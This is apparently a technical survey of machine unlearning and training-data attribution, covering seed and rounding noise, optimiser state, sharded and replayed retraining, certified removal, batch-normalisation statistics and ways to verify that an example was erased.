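All these methods compare two runs that differ only in their data, which is hard to arrange on real hardware. When several processors add up their gradients, the order of the additions can vary, and this can change the rounding. *The FID Lottery* (2026) trained an image-generating model 24 times with the same starting weights, data order and random noise, so that only the order of floating-point operations differed. The final weights were about 5% to 6% of their overall length apart, and one run was 33% away.

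They removed no examples, so this result can't be compared directly with a removal effect. But for that model, a single pair of runs with and without an example could not show that the example had caused a 5% difference. REPLAY has to recreate the original states, so a training log with seeds and data order is also not enough if the hardware can round differently the second time. Deng and colleagues found this source of error small, but their runs had fewer than 100 steps.

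Tiny differences can grow because early training is unstable. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) made two copies of a partly trained network, changed one slightly, and trained both with all training noise removed. Early enough in training, changing a single weight could make the copies end up in different valleys of the loss. This sensitivity fell quickly as training went on. Pretrained networks were orders of magnitude more stable, although more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable.

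Leaving one example out of an early batch usually changes many weights, and in a network this sensitive, removing almost any early example could lead to very different final weights. The trajectory-specific removal effect would then be large and real, but it would be a poor guide to what the network learned from that example. The contrast between early training and fine-tuning may also help explain why MAGIC does well on pretrained models.

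Changing the random seed usually adds more variation still. In *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) trained models on many random subsets of a dataset, with several seeds for each. They measured the ratio $\lambda$ of the variance in the models' outputs due to the seed to the variance due to the choice of subset. If a test averages $R$ seeds per subset, even perfect predictions of the average output can reach a correlation of only $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}$. The last two columns apply this formula to their measured ratios.

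| Model and data | Seed variance ÷ subset variance | Best possible correlation, one seed | Best possible correlation, five seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |
| BERT, QNLI (question answering) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

A method can therefore score poorly on CIFAR-10 because the test is noisy. Single examples are far harder to detect than subsets. Suppose, as a rough guide, that each subset is a random half of 50,000 images and that the images' effects add up. The variance between subsets is then about 12,500 times the square of a typical image's effect, so the seed variance is about 43,000 times that square. Comparing independent runs with and without the image would take about 340,000 runs of each kind before the expected difference was twice its standard error. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse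 Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) gives this noise as a reason for testing methods on groups.

Pairing the runs with and without an example can reduce noise in the measured effect. *LoRIF* (2026) describes an experiment on GPT-2 small in which the paired runs share their starting weights, shuffling and batches, except that one batch omits the example and so has seven instead of eight. Measuring 50 examples with 50 seeds each took 2,550 training runs. Pairing removes noise only while the two runs stay close together, so it works less well when training is unstable.

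### Predicting a distribution instead of one model

Mlodozeniec and colleagues account for the noise by defining influence as a change in the distribution of trained models. They write that "Leave-one-out is not broken, just noisy," and argue that, under their definition, a low correlation with individual retrained models doesn't prove that a method has failed. To predict the distribution of models trained without certain examples, they train several models on the full data and shift each one by its estimated derivative. In their experiments, common attribution methods approximated the real distribution well, even for single examples.

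This answers a different question from MAGIC's, which is about one particular model. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that accurate predictions for individual runs can be averaged over seeds to predict the average model, but you can't tell from a correct average what would have happened in any one run.

An example's average effect across runs may also hide variation that matters. *f-INE* (2025) gives the example of two harmful training points. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing the second raises it by 1 percentage point in a tenth of runs. Their average effects are equal, but a developer who trains many models and keeps the best one gains more from removing the second.

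In one situation the history of the run matters much less. Mlodozeniec and colleagues prove that if plain SGD with a suitably shrinking learning rate settles into a minimum, and some further assumptions hold, the derivative through training approaches

$$H^{+}\,\nabla\ell_i(w)$$

plus a part that lies in directions where the loss is flat. Here $H^{+}$ is the inverse of the Hessian, leaving out those flat directions. This expression is called an influence function, and it uses only the final weights. On a small regression task, its predictions had a correlation of about 0.9 with those from differentiating through the whole run. The part in the flat directions can still depend on the path that training took, and large language models usually stop training before they reach a minimum.

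Most outsiders have only a model's final weights. *Bergson* notes that the developers of models such as Llama and Qwen release only the final checkpoint, so users can apply methods that follow the training run only to their own fine-tuning.

Seed noise also affects tests of unlearning. Lanyon, Finke and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limitation of Evaluating Machine Unlearning*, applied several unlearning methods to image classifiers trained with eleven different seeds. Two of the methods use no randomness, so they give the same result whenever they start from the same trained model. Yet the accuracy these two methods produced on the forget and retain sets varied widely across the eleven models. Running an unlearning method many times on one model would not have revealed this variation.

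## What must a removal procedure change besides the weights?

What a removal procedure must change depends on how the model will be used. A model that only labels images or answers questions uses its weights and, if it has batch normalisation, its running statistics, but not its optimiser state. A developer who resumes training from a saved checkpoint also loads the momentum buffers, squared-gradient averages and step counter, and the next update depends on all of them.

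Correcting only the weights of such a checkpoint can let a deleted example affect the model again, as in the heavy-ball case, where the weight matched the counterfactual run but the buffer did not. Waiting for the buffers to clear doesn't solve this, because by then the example has already changed the weights through the updates.

Starting a new optimiser clears the buffers, and many fine-tuning runs begin this way. But it also discards the retained examples' contributions to those buffers, so the resumed run still differs from one that never used the deleted example. Removal can also corrupt batch normalisation's running statistics. In early tests of *PURGE* (2026), an unlearning method, batches from a single class overwrote these statistics and accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 21.6%.

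### Correcting the weights, the memory or both

In *Form and Function*, Stewart (2026) tested what happens when a procedure corrects only part of the training state. The experiments used online L-BFGS, an optimiser that stores the last few changes in the weights and the matching changes in the gradient. It estimates the curvature of the loss from these pairs and uses the estimate to rescale and redirect each new gradient. Unlearning was meant to recover both the weights and the stored pairs that the optimiser would have had if it had never processed the deleted examples.

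By default, the models had 25 weights and trained on a stream of 5,000 artificial examples. After 500 steps, Stewart deleted five examples, applied a correction and continued training on the rest of the stream. The error combines the distance between the real and counterfactual weights with the difference in how their stored pairs transform a gradient. "Later error" is the total error over the remaining steps, relative to making no correction in the same set-up.

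| Correction | Recent examples: initial error | Later error | Random examples: initial error | Later error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 331 | 1.00 | 188 | 1.00 |
| Weights only | 123 | 0.88 | 322 | 1.02 |
| Memory only, dropping affected pairs | 316 | 0.94 | 188 | 1.00 |
| Replay of the last 5 to 20 steps | 0 | 0 | 205 | 1.00 |
| Replay of the last 25 to 100 steps | 0 | 0 | 0.007 | 0.69 |

Replay was exact for recent deletions because it recomputed the weights and the pairs together from a point before the deleted examples. Dropping pairs did nothing for random deletions because the affected pairs had already left the memory. The deleted examples had still changed the weights, and the optimiser had computed all its newer pairs from those weights.

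Correcting only the weights did better than no correction in 57% of set-ups, but its average later error was more than three times that of no correction because some runs went very badly. Stewart attributes this instability to the mismatch between corrected weights and uncorrected memory. However, the correction was a single approximate step, which typically reduced the error in the weights only from 186 to 100. The test therefore can't separate the effect of the old memory from the effect of imperfectly corrected weights.

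The sizes of the errors are also hard to interpret because the table pools two kinds of problem. Half the evidence comes from quadratic losses and half from logistic regression, where the later errors were about a million times larger.

Stewart also derives a certificate for the whole state. If every step multiplies the gap between two runs by at most $\rho < 1$, the gap left by the deletion shrinks steadily, and enough random noise can hide what remains. The proof needs strongly convex losses, whose curvature is positive in every direction, and updates that always bring two runs closer. Neural networks do not generally meet these conditions. Even in some of the quadratic tests, the gap grew for a while after the deletion.

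This is a small preprint about an optimiser that few people use for large networks, and Stewart's companion paper, *Shape of Memory* (2026), also studies second-order optimisers. The numbers don't measure how large the problem is under Adam. The general point still applies to Adam, because its next step also depends on both the weights and the stored averages. Liu and Li's experiments with Pythia give more direct evidence, because changing Adam's first moment without the matching change in its second moment disturbed the loss far more than changing both.

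### Retraining and sharding

Full retraining removes an example from everything that training produces, including the optimiser state and the running statistics. The developer has to keep the remaining data and the training code, and each deletion takes another full training run.

*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) proposes a faster method called SISA, for "sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated". It splits the training data into shards, trains a separate model on each and combines their predictions, for instance by majority vote. Examples in different shards never affect each other's gradients, so deleting an example requires retraining only the model for its shard.

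The developer also divides each shard into slices and adds them to training one at a time, saving the model's weights before each new slice. To delete an example, the developer can then restart training from the last checkpoint before the slice that contains it. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, the developer stores as many as 1,000 sets of weights.

Checkpoints can store the weights alone if the optimiser is reset at the start of each slice. If momentum or Adam's averages carry over between slices, the checkpoints must include them too, which roughly triples the storage for Adam.

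With 20 shards and 50 slices, SISA handled eight deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as retraining, and 18 deletions from a dataset of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. On ImageNet, a much harder image-classification task, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of images whose correct label was among the model's top five predictions fell by 19 percentage points. Each model is trained on only a small part of the data, which lowers accuracy more on difficult tasks.

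Starting from a pretrained network reduced the loss of accuracy to about two points, but SISA then can't remove examples from the pretraining data. The speed-up from sharding also disappears once there are about three times as many requests as shards, because by then most of the models need retraining.

### Replaying the recorded run

Replay trains a single model in the ordinary way. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) recorded fine-tuning runs so that they could be repeated exactly, but with chosen examples left out. For each small batch, the log contains the example identifiers in order, the random seed, the learning rate and the optimiser step number. The developer also saves occasional checkpoints of the weights and optimiser state.

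To delete examples, the system finds the first training step that used any of them and loads the last checkpoint before that step. It then repeats the rest of training with a dummy sequence in place of each deleted example, so it doesn't need the deleted text. The dummy's loss has a weight of zero and adds nothing to the gradient. The system sums the losses instead of averaging them, so that a deletion doesn't rescale the gradients of the retained examples.

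A batch that contained only deleted examples needs a special rule. Even with a zero gradient, an AdamW step would change the weights through old momentum and weight decay, and would advance the step counter. X's system skips the step. Taking the step would be an equally legitimate way to define training without the examples, but it would produce a different model.

The replay matched a separate run of the same counterfactual in every stored bit of the weights and the AdamW state. This held for four deletions from Pythia-160M's training data, for a random 5% of the data for Pythia-2.8B, and for 400 of 4,000 examples for Llama 3.2 1B. The two runs shared most of their code, so the comparison would miss an error common to both. The match still shows that momentum and adaptive scaling don't prevent exact removal if the run was set up for replay.

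In experiments on the smallest model, X also tried leaving the deleted rows out of their batches without putting dummies in their place, and repacking the retained examples into new batches. The table gives the distance between the resulting weights and those from exact replay.

| Examples deleted | Share of the run repeated | Distance when rows are left out | Distance after repacking |
|---|---|---|---|
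| 20, early in the run | 100% | 3.19 | 3.24 |
| 203, in the middle | 80% | 1.72 | 2.60 |
| 203, late in the run | 41% | 0.33 | 1.95 |
| 1,013, at random | 100% | 3.24 | 3.19 |

All three procedures train on the same retained examples. Leaving out a row whose loss already has zero weight shouldn't change the gradient except through rounding, so rounding probably explains most of the third column. The distance in that column also depends much more on how many steps are repeated than on how many examples are deleted. Anyone who checks a deletion by comparing weights therefore has to specify the exact procedure that produced the reference weights.

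With batch normalisation, the procedure would also have to specify whether the dummies count towards the batch statistics. The language models in these tests don't use batch normalisation.

The log takes little space. For Pythia-2.8B it came to 4.1 megabytes, compared with 11.1 gigabytes for one checkpoint. The computation is the main cost. If a run uses each example once and $m$ randomly placed examples have to go, the expected share of the run to repeat is about

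$$\frac{m}{m+1},$$

even with a checkpoint at every step. That is half the run for one example and 95% for 20. Deleting the random 5% from Pythia-2.8B took 3,136 seconds, while the original run took 3,183.

Replay saves a smaller share of the run when training lasts more epochs. In the photograph classifier's 90-epoch run, every picture first appears during the first epoch, so deleting one picture means repeating 99.4% of the run on average, which saves almost nothing over retraining with the same seed.

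X tested replay only on short runs that started from published models. It used only single GPUs, so the tests avoided the varying rounding that occurs when a run is spread over many processors. A developer also can't use the method without a suitable log and checkpoints from the model's original training.

A removal procedure must also deal with its own checkpoints and log. Every checkpoint saved after the example was first used still contains the example's effect, and the log still lists the example's identifier, which could itself be personal data. X did not test a series of deletion requests, which would require the developer to replace old checkpoints after each one.

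### What do certified methods assume?

Certified unlearning bounds the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights, then adds enough random noise to hide the difference. This satisfies the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition from the first section without exact reconstruction. The bound has to come from a mathematical analysis of training, so the certificate holds only for the training procedures that the analysis covers.

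*Rewind-to-Delete* (Mu and Klabjan, 2024) covers networks trained with plain full-batch gradient descent. The method goes back to a checkpoint saved $K$ steps before the end of training, takes $K$ steps on the retained data and adds noise to the weights. Unlike the checkpoint in exact replay, this one was trained on the deleted examples, so the noise has to mask their remaining effect.

The theorem assumes that no example's gradient is longer than $G$ and that no curvature exceeds $L$. For $m$ deleted examples out of $n$ and a run of $T$ steps, the noise added to each weight has standard deviation

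$$\sigma = \frac{2mG\sqrt{2\log(1.25/\delta)}}{Ln\varepsilon}\,h(K), \qquad h(K) \approx (1+\eta L)^T - (1+\eta L)^K,$$

where the approximation for $h$ holds when $m$ is small compared with $n$. Suppose that $\eta L = 0.01$ and $T = 1{,}000$. Rewinding half the run then reduces the required noise by less than 1%, rewinding 90% reduces it by 37%, and rewinding 99% reduces it by 91%. The formula assumes that two runs separate as fast as the limit on curvature allows, so it may demand much more noise than a real network needs.

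Plain gradient descent has no optimiser state, so a checkpoint of the weights contains everything needed to continue training. With momentum, the checkpoint would also need to include the momentum buffer, and the proof would have to track the gap in both the weights and the buffer.

Mu and Klabjan (2025), in *Descend or Rewind?*, extend the certificate to mini-batch SGD and compare it with other certificates that use only gradients. The eight methods in the comparison use gradient descent or SGD, some with clipping, projection or added noise, and none uses momentum or Adam. Qiao and colleagues also state their guarantee for SGD.

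Other certificates avoid having to account for the optimiser by assuming that training has reached a minimum of the loss. *On Optimization Complexity of Second-Order Certified Unlearning* (2026) starts from such a minimum. If the loss has only one minimum, the route that training took to it doesn't matter. But *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) acknowledges that training usually stops before an exact minimum, and *SoK* (2026), a survey, points out that modern networks don't have the convex losses that many certificates require.

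A certificate may also cover only what the developer releases. *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) calls an unlearning algorithm "perfect" if its guarantee extends to the full internal state. Some of the paper's algorithms keep a secret state that doesn't meet the guarantee, so only the published models meet it. That is enough if people only use the model, but not if the developer hands over a checkpoint for further training.

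### A certificate for any optimiser

The method in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) covers models trained with Adam or momentum because it requires no assumption about how training produced the weights. It first shrinks the weight vector to a maximum length $C_0$, then fine-tunes on the retained data, limiting the length of each gradient and adding noise at every step. This makes the results from any two starting points within the length limit hard to tell apart, including those from models trained with and without the deleted examples.

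The fine-tuning doesn't use the old momentum or Adam averages, so a developer can discard them. It also limits the length of the whole batch gradient, so the guarantee holds even though batch normalisation links the retained examples. But the guarantee covers only the values that the noisy fine-tuning steps update, so it would not cover running statistics carried over from the original model.

The definition is weaker than requiring the result to match the retrained model. It compares the result with a retrained model that has undergone the same noisy fine-tuning, so the noise may damage both models equally without violating the guarantee.

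The noise can be very large. For the simplest version, with $T$ steps and a learning rate that Koloskova and colleagues give as an example, the standard deviation per weight is

$$\sigma = \frac{6C_0}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{\frac{\log(1/\delta)}{T}}.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$, $\delta = 0.00001$ and 10,000 steps, this is about $0.2\,C_0$. In a network with a million weights, each step would add a noise vector about 200 times as long as the longest weight vector allowed at the start. Koloskova and colleagues use a more refined calculation in practice, but the noise is still a serious problem. In *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning*, Dolgova and Stich (2026) applied the method to a small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy fell from 88% to below 20%, and 300 steps of ordinary fine-tuning did not restore it.

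They also argue that a guarantee of this kind can't be both accurate and much faster than retraining. The guarantee holds for every starting point, and the developer fixes the number of steps in advance, so random weights put through the same steps must end up about as accurate as trained weights. If those steps preserved the accuracy of a trained model, they could also train a new one from scratch just as fast.

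Their solution adds noise to one block of weights at a time. It also replaces $C_0$ with an estimate of the distance between the trained model and a retrained one, which reduces the noise and avoids much of the collapse. But the guarantee then holds only if the estimate is right, and the distance depends on how the model was trained, including the choice of optimiser.

### Private training as a certificate

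Differentially private training could also certify removal for Adam. If a training algorithm is differentially private, its output satisfies the $(\varepsilon, \delta)$ definition for removing one example, even if the developer changes nothing. When the algorithm adds noise to each gradient before the optimiser uses it, the guarantee also covers momentum buffers and Adam's averages, because the optimiser computes them only from noisy gradients. *DP-MicroAdam* (2025) proposes a private Adam-type optimiser.

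The developer has to choose private training in advance and accept its noise, and the guarantee weakens as more examples are removed. Private training also rules out ordinary batch normalisation. Bourtoule and colleagues object that differential privacy only limits each example's contribution, whereas deletion is meant to remove it entirely. This objection applies to every certificate with $\varepsilon$ above zero.

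As of late 2026, no certificate appears to track momentum or Adam through ordinary neural network training, or to account for how batch normalisation links examples during it. The available guarantees depend on restricting the training algorithm, adding noise during training, or adding enough noise afterwards to make the training history irrelevant.

### Why the forget set alone is not enough

A model's training history still matters after the optimiser is reset, because the weights also depend on that history. In their language-model experiments, Yu and colleagues started a new optimiser and a new learning-rate schedule for each dataset. Identical unlearning still gave different results after different training orders, and old optimiser buffers can't explain the difference.

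For linear models, gradient ascent on the forget set provably widens the gap between models trained in different orders, so the resulting models can't all match the retrained reference.

For the language models, the forget set contained refusals to answer unsafe questions. The other three datasets covered instruction following, questions about fictional authors and mathematics problems, always in that order. Removing the refusals leaves every version of a model with the same training sequence, so all versions share one retrained reference, apart from random variation.

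The table shows how far the average log probability of the refusals fell after one epoch of gradient ascent. A larger number means more forgetting.

| Position of the refusals in training | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 7.9 | 14.9 |
| Second | 5.3 | 7.2 |
| Third | 6.3 | 8.2 |
| Last | 0.2 | 2.9 |

Stopping early wouldn't make the results agree, because the versions already differed after a few steps. Checking the model's predictions before choosing a procedure isn't enough either, because some versions gave nearly identical predictions on both the refusals and the author questions before unlearning, but then diverged.

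The training order also affected what a model forgot. In a smaller test, Yu and colleagues trained a 3-billion-weight Llama model on 40 unsafe prompts, each with a refusal and two differently worded unsafe answers. They then used gradient ascent on one of the unsafe answers. Only that wording became less likely in four of the six training orders, while both wordings became less likely in the other two.

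They did not train the retrained references, so the experiments show that the versions disagree but not which came closest.

Methods that also use the retained data often alternate between steps that raise the loss on the forget set and steps that lower it on the retain set. If both kinds of step share one momentum buffer, they interfere. With $\beta = 0.9$, a step on the retain set also applies 90% of the forget gradient from the step before. *DualOptim* (Zhong, Luo and Liu, 2025) therefore uses separate optimisers for forgetting and retaining, with Adam for the forgetting steps.

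Zhong and colleagues tested this on ResNet-18 by removing random 10% subsets of CIFAR-10. The results varied less across forget sets and came closer to those of retraining on measures such as accuracy and resistance to membership inference. They also prove that separate buffers give a lower worst-case bound on the variance of the weights. But their proof assumes both buffers start at zero, so it doesn't cover momentum left over from the original training run.

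## Do batch-normalisation statistics distort tests of erasure?

An unlearning method can correct every weight in a batch-normalised network and still leave the wrong running statistics. These stored means and variances affect every prediction, so they affect the accuracy figures that researchers use to judge whether unlearning worked.

During training, each batch updates these running averages. For the mean, the rule is

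$$r \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,r + \alpha\,\bar h,$$

where $\bar h$ is the batch mean and $\alpha$ is often 0.1. The rule uses no gradient.

At $\alpha = 0.1$, nearly all of the stored mean comes from the last few dozen batches. An example last used before those batches contributes almost nothing to the mean directly, but may still affect it through the weights that produced the activations.

The stored statistics become inaccurate if the weights change and the statistics don't. Suppose a layer normalises the signal $h = wx$, where $w = 1$ and $x$ has mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and has stored those two values. An unlearning method then raises $w$ to 1.5 without updating them. The signal now has mean 3 and standard deviation 1.5, but the layer still subtracts 2 and divides by 1, so the normalised values have mean 1 and standard deviation 1.5 instead of 0 and 1. If the layer used batch statistics,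 as in training, the change to $w$ would not have affected the normalised values.

Deleted data usually has a much smaller effect on the stored mean. If the developer deletes 2% of the examples and their average $x$ is 3, the mean of the rest is 1.98 instead of 2.

### Refitting the statistics of released models

A reference model retrained without the removed examples gets its running statistics only from retained data. An unlearned model's statistics depend on the unlearning code. Some methods keep the original model's statistics, while others update them as the weights change, often on batches that include the examples being removed.

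Shen and Li (2026), in *Published Unlearning Numbers Move Per Checkpoint*, measured how much this matters for models released by other researchers. They kept every weight fixed and replaced the running statistics with exact means and variances computed from 8,000 retained training images. They then remeasured accuracy on the forget set, other retained images and test images.

The models came from two public collections of unlearned image classifiers, MU-Bench and Unlearning Comparator. Shen and Li kept the 263 models whose published accuracies they could reproduce to within two percentage points. For 221 of these, they repeated the refit ten times with different retained images and different random image alterations. They counted a model as moved only if its accuracy rose by more than 1.2 points in all ten refits, a margin they took from the typical variation between random seeds in MU-Bench's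 published results.

By this rule, forget-set accuracy moved in 47 of the 221 models, retained accuracy in 39 and test accuracy in 40. The median change among the 47 was 2.2 points. That count would be 56 with a margin of 1.0 point and 31 with a margin of 1.5.

A method's average can hide these changes. On CIFAR-100, refitting raised the forget accuracy of models unlearned with NegGrad, a gradient ascent method, by an average of only 0.83 points. The 90% confidence interval for that average was within the margin, yet 8 of the 45 models moved. Shen and Li also looked for a way to predict which models would move without refitting them. The distance between a model's weights and the original model's was a significant predictor in only four of nine groups, so an auditor has to run the refit to find out.

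Refitting itself seems to add little error. Refitting the ten retrained references in Unlearning Comparator changed their accuracy on the retained classes by 0.014 points on average.

### When the verdict changes

MU-Bench accepts an unlearned model if its forget accuracy and test accuracy differ by at most 0.05, or five percentage points. One model in the collection had unlearned 2% of the CIFAR-100 training images through "bad teaching", which trains the network to imitate an incompetent one on the forget set. It passed with a gap of 0.0414, but the refit raised the gap to 0.0573, so the model failed even though its weights were the same.

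This could still be an ordinary effect of refitting. Shen and Li estimated from models that had not undergone unlearning that a refit can move a result by about 0.736 points for reasons unrelated to removal. The bad-teaching model ended 0.73 points past the limit, just under that amount.

Applying the refit's effect to the published accuracies changed twelve verdicts, some from pass to fail and others from fail to pass. Four changes were larger than the allowance. Only two models, both CIFAR-10 models from MU-Bench, passed both checks and kept their new verdict in all ten refits.

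Shen and Li also trained their own CIFAR-100 models and chose unlearning settings that would leave them near the limit. Refitting shifted forget accuracy by more than a 1.9-point margin in 20 of the 45 models, but changed no verdicts. Thirty of the models were already over the limit, and refitting usually widened the gap by raising forget accuracy more than test accuracy.

Passing MU-Bench's criterion is also weak evidence of successful unlearning. The criterion compares two accuracies of the same model, so a network that guesses at random can pass. In another group of networks that Shen and Li trained, gradient ascent had turned the weights of several into invalid numbers, and those passed too.

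### Does removed data survive in the statistics?

Shen and Li tested whether the changes occur because the stored statistics still contain traces of the removed examples, which the refit clears out. They used the ten CIFAR-100 models with the largest changes and the ten with the smallest. They kept the pool at 8,000 images but replaced some retained images with removed ones. When removed images made up the same share of the pool as of the training data, forget accuracy changed by 0.015 points on average. With every removed image in the pool, the average change was only 0.057 points. The largest average change for any one model was 0.27 points.

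The models that moved most had batch-normalisation statistics further from their refitted values. The typical distance, in standard deviations of each signal, was 0.0081 for the ten models that moved most and 0.0029 for the ten that moved least. Adding removed images in their natural proportion shifted the statistics by about 0.0006 in both groups.

More direct evidence comes from networks they trained on photographs of house numbers. They ran each unlearning procedure twice, once updating the running statistics and once keeping the old ones. Both runs normalised with batch statistics during unlearning, so the final weights were identical. For the procedure that simply continued training on retained images, test accuracy was 95.7% with the updated statistics and 86.2% with the old ones. The original weights had also reached 95.7% with the old statistics, so the mismatch between old statistics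 and new weights caused the drop.

Stale statistics explain the changes in accuracy after refitting better than surviving data does, although one result seems to favour surviving data. Shen and Li read the released code to find which methods regularly update the statistics on batches containing removed examples. Refitting changed accuracy by an average of 1.9 points for those methods, but by only 0.03 points for retraining and CF-k, which make no such updates. However, CF-k keeps the original model's statistics, to which the removed class had contributed, and refitting still barely changed its accuracy. This and the image-swapping test both support stale statistics as the explanation. It remains unclear which details of a method make its statistics more or less stale.

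*Forget the Data, Keep the Capability* (2026) also found little sign of a leak when removing people's identities from a system that matches photographs of pedestrians. Freezing the running statistics during unlearning changed the score of a membership inference attack by only 0.006.

### Why did another study find changes of 78 points?

*The BatchNorm Illusion* (Kalani, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) applied the same kind of refit to models from nine unlearning methods. Shen and Li report that the refit changed forget accuracy by up to 78 points without changing any weights, and that the effect disappeared in a control network without normalisation. A model could therefore appear to have forgotten the removed images and then recognise them again after the refit.

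The two studies used different models. Kalani and colleagues trained their own, while most of the models in Shen and Li's main counts had already passed a benchmark's criterion. Shen and Li also found large changes among released models that failed their criterion, where retained accuracy rose by as much as 58.6 points.

Batch-normalisation statistics produced a change in the house-number networks as large as the one Kalani and colleagues found. One procedure, which relabelled the removed images, left test accuracy at 13% when the statistics were not updated. Refitting the statistics then raised accuracy on the removed images by an average of 79.6 points. But networks retrained without those images still recognised more than 90% of them, so the low accuracy before refitting came from damage to the network, not successful erasure.

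If the developer had deleted a whole class, high accuracy on that class after a refit would be a clear failure, because a retrained model would never predict it. Shen and Li found that accuracy on the deleted class stayed at or near zero in the class-deletion models where the refit restored accuracy on the retained data. For one method, though, the refit moved the models' outputs about 1.7% of the way from the retrained reference back towards the original model.

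Anyone with the weights and a few thousand suitable images can refit the batch-normalisation statistics. If a model's apparent forgetting depends on bad statistics, they can undo it without further training.

### Freezing the statistics during unlearning

The early runs in *PURGE* tried to remove a whole class. Single-class batches overwrote the stored batch-normalisation statistics, and accuracy collapsed within a few hundred steps. At $\alpha = 0.1$, 22 such batches in a row would replace 90% of a stored mean.

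In *Testing the "Benign Running Statistics" Hypothesis*, Saffarini substituted single-class statistics into networks at inference. The results ruled out the idea that this substitution affects accuracy in the same way as any other shift in the data.

*PURGE* solved the problem by switching the batch-normalisation layers to evaluation mode during unlearning, so that they normalised with the stored statistics and didn't update them. "We froze the statistics" could describe this procedure or the one in the house-number experiment, where keeping the old statistics reduced accuracy. The two differ in how the layers normalised while the weights were changing. In evaluation mode, the loss depends on the stored statistics, so gradient steps can adapt the weights to them. In the house-number networks, the weights adapted to batch statistics, and the old stored values replaced those only afterwards.

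Evaluation mode also leaves the original statistics in the model, including any contribution from deleted examples. The image-swapping test suggests that this contribution has little effect on accuracy, but a developer who claims exact removal would still need to replace the statistics.

### Which models does this affect?

These results apply to networks with batch normalisation, which are mostly convolutional image models. Most large language models use layer or RMS normalisation, which stores no running averages, so the results are not evidence about unlearning in those models.

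Other kinds of model can still store values fitted to data. For example, quantising a network means storing its internal signals as small integers to save memory and computation. Each group of signals needs a scale, which developers often choose by running sample data through the network. Shen and Li refitted these scales on retained images for 118 models, including 47 vision transformers with layer normalisation, and no model's accuracy moved past the 1.2-point margin. When they fitted the scales entirely to removed images, 3 of the 71 convolutional networks moved past it, one by 6.1 points, but none of the transformers did.

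### What should a release record?

Shen and Li searched 42 unlearning papers and found 19 that compared batch-normalised networks with a retrained reference. Only four of the 19 mentioned running statistics. One was *PURGE*. In another, Newatia and colleagues warn that removing the forget set changes the batch statistics for the retained examples.

Released models already include the running statistics, but the two collections don't record how the statistics were computed. Shen and Li recommend that developers record which data they used, how they altered the images and how they averaged the results. An outsider can't reliably reconstruct these details from the finished model.

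Refitting the batch-normalisation statistics can lower accuracy if the images are not altered as they were in training. In an early version of their test, Shen and Li refitted the statistics on images prepared for evaluation, although the networks had trained on randomly cropped and flipped ones. A model that had never undergone unlearning lost 2.55 points of test accuracy as a result, compared with only 0.08 when they used the training alterations. Correcting this mistake also cut the largest average change for any method in MU-Bench from 5.0 points to 2.5.

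They also recommend that developers publish accuracy both with the released statistics and after a refit, and describe the refit procedure. Ten refits of one model took less than 40 minutes on part of a single GPU. They advise against replacing the released statistics with the refitted ones, because the refit is only one reasonable way to compute the statistics and users will run the model as released.

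## What can someone who claims to have erased an example show?

A developer who says a photograph is gone from a model could mean several things. The table lists five possible claims, from weakest to strongest.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The model no longer outputs the example | Varied attempts to draw it out | Stale batch-normalisation statistics, or a little more training |
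| A membership test does no better than chance | Many guesses, usually over many models | A damaged model, or a weak test |
| Outputs match those of retrained models | Several models retrained without the example | Information left in hidden layers or in the optimiser state |
| Weights match in distribution | A proof about the training and removal procedures | An optimiser or a kind of loss that the proof does not cover |
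| The training process excluded the example | A record that an outsider can check | Rounding differences, or a record that names other data |

A stronger claim of erasure doesn't always imply the weaker ones. A model retrained without a photograph may still label it correctly, so a model can match the retrained one and still label the photograph correctly.

The survey *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025) sorts verification methods into tests of a model's behaviour and tests of its parameters. The last claim needs a different kind of evidence because it is about how the developer made the model.

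### Has the model stopped producing the example?

A language model that stops reciting a passage may have lost it, or may still recite it when given a different prompt. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive*, found that tests can either overstate or understate how well unlearning worked. Some tests give the model so much new information that they reteach it the material, which makes successful unlearning look like failure. Results also varied considerably from task to task.

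Bhattacharjee and colleagues show that a network's outputs can reveal little about whether training examples have been erased. They poisoned 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images so that a hidden trigger would control an image classifier's output, and assumed that a defender had found a tenth of the poisoned images. Editing the network's last layer cut the attack's success rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, depending on the trigger. One training step on 120 clean and 8 poisoned images then raised it back to between 76% and 100%. In a clean network, the attack's success rate was only 1% to 2% after the same step.

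Retraining without the known poisoned images deleted their influence exactly but failed the output test. The attack still worked 76% to 100% of the time, because the network still learned the trigger from the undiscovered ones. The edit passed the same test even though the trigger survived inside the network.

### What does a membership test measure?

Whether a test does better than chance can only be judged over many guesses, because a single guess about one photograph in one model doesn't show how good the test is. An auditor who cares about one photograph therefore has to run training and removal repeatedly, with and without the photograph, and count how often the test correctly distinguishes the two cases.

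A good score on such a test doesn't mean that the weights are close to those of a retrained model. In *Unrolling SGD*, Thudi and colleagues compared 27 triplets of models, varying the batch size, learning rate and amount of training. Each triplet had an original model, a model retrained without a chosen example, and a model produced by using amnesiac unlearning to remove that example from the original. They computed a privacy risk score, which uses the unlearned model's outputs to estimate the probability that the example was in the training data. They also measured the distance between the unlearned and retrained weights.

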